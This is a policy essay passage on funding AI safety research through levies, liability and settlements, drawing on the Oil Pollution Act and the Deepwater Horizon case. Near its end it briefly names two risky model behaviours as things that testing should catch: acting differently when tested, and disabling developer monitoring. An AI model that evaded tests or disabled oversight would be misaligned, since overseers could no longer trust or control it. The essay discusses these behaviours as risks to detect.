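Title VII of the act, *Public Law 101-380* (1990), allowed federal agencies to spend up to $21.25 million a year from the fund on oil pollution research. Another $6 million a year was available for regional research grants from 1991 to 1995. But all of this was "subject to appropriations", so the money depended on later spending decisions. Most of the programme therefore falls outside the definition of compelled research funding.

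GAO's *Federal Oil And Gas* (2011) reports that agencies spent about $163 million on oil pollution research in fiscal years 2000 to 2010, including about $145 million from the fund. The fund's share averaged roughly $13 million a year, less than two-thirds of the main ceiling in the 1990 act. Total annual spending fell from $17.2 million to $10.3 million over the period.

Congress had given a committee of agencies 180 days to write a research plan. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Federal Research and Technologies for Oil Spill Prevention and Response Act* (2010) dates the first plan to April 1992, more than a year late. The committee of agencies last updated the plan in 1997, so it did not reflect the later growth in deepwater drilling. Some of the research set out in the 1990 act never took place.

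One reason may be that research was never central to the bills. Jones lists four reasons for passing them, which concern compensation, liability, the burden on taxpayers and a simpler legal system, but none concerns research. After fourteen years of drafting, the bills had a strong compensation fund but a weak research clause. Advocates who prepare an AI bill would need to negotiate the research share as carefully as the tax.

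The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an even larger spill. The Senate committee then proposed a research fund of $25 million a year, drawn from federal oil and gas royalties, but the bill never became law. Prosecutors did secure research funding. In 2013 BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed in their plea deals to pay $500 million to the National Academy of Sciences for a 30-year research programme. This compelled funding was more than three times what the oil tax fund had spent on research in 11 years. It is good evidence for the liability-first strategy, though the money came only after a catastrophe.

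### How often warnings change policy

The *Exxon Valdez* spill is famous partly because it changed the law, so it is weak evidence of how often disasters do. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared natural disasters with changes in disaster policy in 85 countries over eight years. They found that neither the number nor the severity of disasters was generally associated with better policy. Natural disasters have no manufacturer to blame or tax, however, so the finding may not apply to AI.

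Evidence on AI also suggests that a steady run of small incidents won't produce a levy. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined responses to 1,060 AI incidents and found changes in law or policy after 79 of them, or 7.45 percent. Even that figure includes companies' changes to their own rules, such as TikTok adding a Dutch version of its privacy policy. Most AI incidents are minor, so the figure is a poor guide to what would follow a catastrophe.

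*Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a warning would work only if it were sudden, surprising and early enough to matter, and if people blamed AI for it and wanted restraint rather than more AI. A pandemic that began with AI-assisted work on a pathogen could fail the last two conditions. Investigators might never prove that AI had helped, just as they still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and governments might respond by funding AI for vaccine research. The essay is by supporters of a halt to frontier AI development, who would consider a research levy far too weak. A levy requires less public hostility to AI than a halt does, so a weaker warning might be enough to bring one about.

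The response to a disaster could also make things worse. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says a minimal or badly misdirected reaction is quite possible, and compares it to the handling of COVID-19. A hurried legislature might fund only defences against the last attack, or grant companies immunity in return for help with the emergency. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this uncertainty is a reason to plan responses in advance. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that campaigners who want to prevent disasters should not count on one to help them.

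*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more technical reason to doubt that a warning would slow the AI race. It models the race as a game in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. That harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following, so a warning that raises everyone's estimate of it changes little. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning speeds up the race. In this model, only changing the payoffs, for instance through liability, would slow it.

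This argument favours the liability-first side, because a levy of 1 percent of revenue would hardly change any company's incentive to race. The argument assumes that disasters hurt all developers equally, which would be false if a disaster bankrupted only the company responsible. The purpose of a research levy, however, is to pay for knowledge about how to make systems safer, which developers would need even if liability had persuaded them to slow down.

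### The risks of a weak early levy

An early levy may be small because the companies are strong when they negotiate it. They might win seats on the board that distributes the money, and then point to their payments as proof that they act responsibly. Cigarette makers used their 1954 research committee this way, though they funded it voluntarily.

In a more recent example, oil companies created the Marine Spill Response Corporation after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The non-profit began with $30 million to $35 million for a five-year research programme, then closed the programme, saying it had achieved its objectives. In 2010 the staff of a national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster asked five large oil companies what they spent on spill cleanup research, and reported the answers in *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*. The companies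 cited their support for response organisations, although the corporation no longer had a research budget. ExxonMobil said it had spent about $60 million on containment and cleanup technology over 20 years. It spent $1.05 billion on all research and development in 2009.

Careful drafting can reduce this danger. A levy act could state that payment neither limits a company's liability nor counts as evidence that it took reasonable care. It could also keep company employees off the board. No clause can stop a company from advertising its contributions, but doing so would hardly set it apart from competitors that also pay the tax.

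A low first rate could also become permanent. The oil tax did rise from 5 to 9 cents, but the first increase took 18 years.

### Dormant powers and fees that grow

A legislature that won't impose a levy today might allow one later. Britain's gambling levy began as a power that ministers left unused for almost two decades. America's 1986 oil tax was even harder to start, because it needed another act of Congress. In both cases, preparing the law early saved drafting time but left the hard political decision for later.

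A dormant AI levy would work better if a regulator could start it without new legislation. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a system in which the Federal Communications Commission sets what telephone companies pay towards affordable service, so such a power is probably constitutional if Congress gives enough guidance. But an administration that dismisses AI risk would leave the power unused. Congress could instead set a starting date and require a vote to cancel the levy, so that researchers would get the money if Congress did nothing. Companies would fight that version almost as hard as an immediate levy.

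A small fee that can grow raises some money at once. It also creates a register of payers and a group of researchers who would defend the programme. New York's oversight charge could serve as the base if the legislature added a share for research.

The oil tax shows how a levy's revenue can grow without much of it going to research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the restored tax raised $5.67 billion in fiscal years 2007 to 2018, an average of more than $470 million a year. Yet agencies still spent only $10.3 million on oil pollution research in 2010, two years after Congress voted to raise the rate. A law setting a growing AI fee would need to reserve a fixed percentage of the revenue for research, paid without an annual vote.

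A fund for AI safety research would also need a different stopping rule from the one Congress gave an earlier oil fund. Oil companies paid 5 cents a barrel on oil from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline until the fund reached its limit in 1981. A limit suits a compensation fund, which needs only enough to cover a bad spill, but safety research on a changing technology has no such limit.

### What could trigger an AI levy

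Another compromise is a levy that starts or rises when a measurable condition is met. It could appeal to people who doubt the danger, because they would expect to pay little. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, once said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Legislators could ask executives who hold that view to say in advance what evidence would be enough.

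A count of incidents is probably the worst trigger for compelled funding, though it is the obvious one. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) shows that databases define incidents differently. One includes events that nearly caused harm, while another counts only events that become public. Counts also rise with media coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that coverage of Cruise suspending its service in October 2023 increased reports about self-driving cars in one database. California's official records, however, showed Cruise collisions falling to almost none.

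Mandatory reports to a regulator would be more consistent. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide beforehand which events count as incidents and report them within 24 hours. But a levy tied to those reports would give companies a financial reason to conceal incidents. If a report raised the levy by 1 percent of revenue, a company with $30 billion in revenue would pay $300 million more a year. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so concealing an incident would cost far less than reporting it.

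A panel of experts could judge each incident instead. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested criteria on ten incidents, varying details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result changed. A Russian-linked network of websites that planted propaganda in AI training data met the criteria for escalation. OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting did not, because AI had not helped cause the attack. Both results are defensible for an international emergency system, but many voters would probably choose the opposite ones for a levy, so a legislature would have to write its own criteria.

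| Possible trigger | Who would measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in public databases | Volunteers and researchers | Follows media coverage |
| Serious incidents reported by law | AI companies | Rewards concealment |
| Deaths or damage confirmed by an inquiry | Official investigators | Comes late, and AI's role may be unclear |
| Dangerous abilities found in tests | Government or independent testers | Experts disagree about thresholds, and models may behave differently when tested |
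| Revenue or computing power | Tax authorities or regulators | Shows size, not danger |

Test results are the best trigger for funding research on catastrophic risk, because they can come before any harm. Testers might find, for example, that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, or that an agent can disable the monitoring its developer relies on. The threshold would be open to dispute, and a company could refuse to give testers access unless the law required it. A sensible levy might start at a low percentage of revenue, which could pay for the tests, and rise when independent testers confirm one of a short list of such abilities.

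### Research terms ready for a settlement

Template terms for research funding in settlements cost almost nothing to draft and require no legislation. Several states suing OpenAI already share lawyers and large parts of their complaints, so a well-drafted template could spread quickly. It could specify a fixed sum, immediate payment or a guarantee in case of bankruptcy, an independent board, open competition for grants, access to the company's models and freedom to publish. The tobacco, opioid and Meta settlements each lacked at least some of these terms.

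The Oil Pollution Act is a precedent for deciding in advance who will control settlement money. It authorised councils of federal and state officials that, according to GAO, now manage billions of dollars from settlements over the *Exxon Valdez* and Deepwater Horizon spills. A state could pass a law directing a fixed share of any AI settlement to an independent research fund. Companies would have less reason to oppose such a law than a levy, because it would divide money they had already agreed to pay. Stronger resistance might come from legislators who wanted to spend the money themselves, as in Oklahoma after the Purdue settlement.
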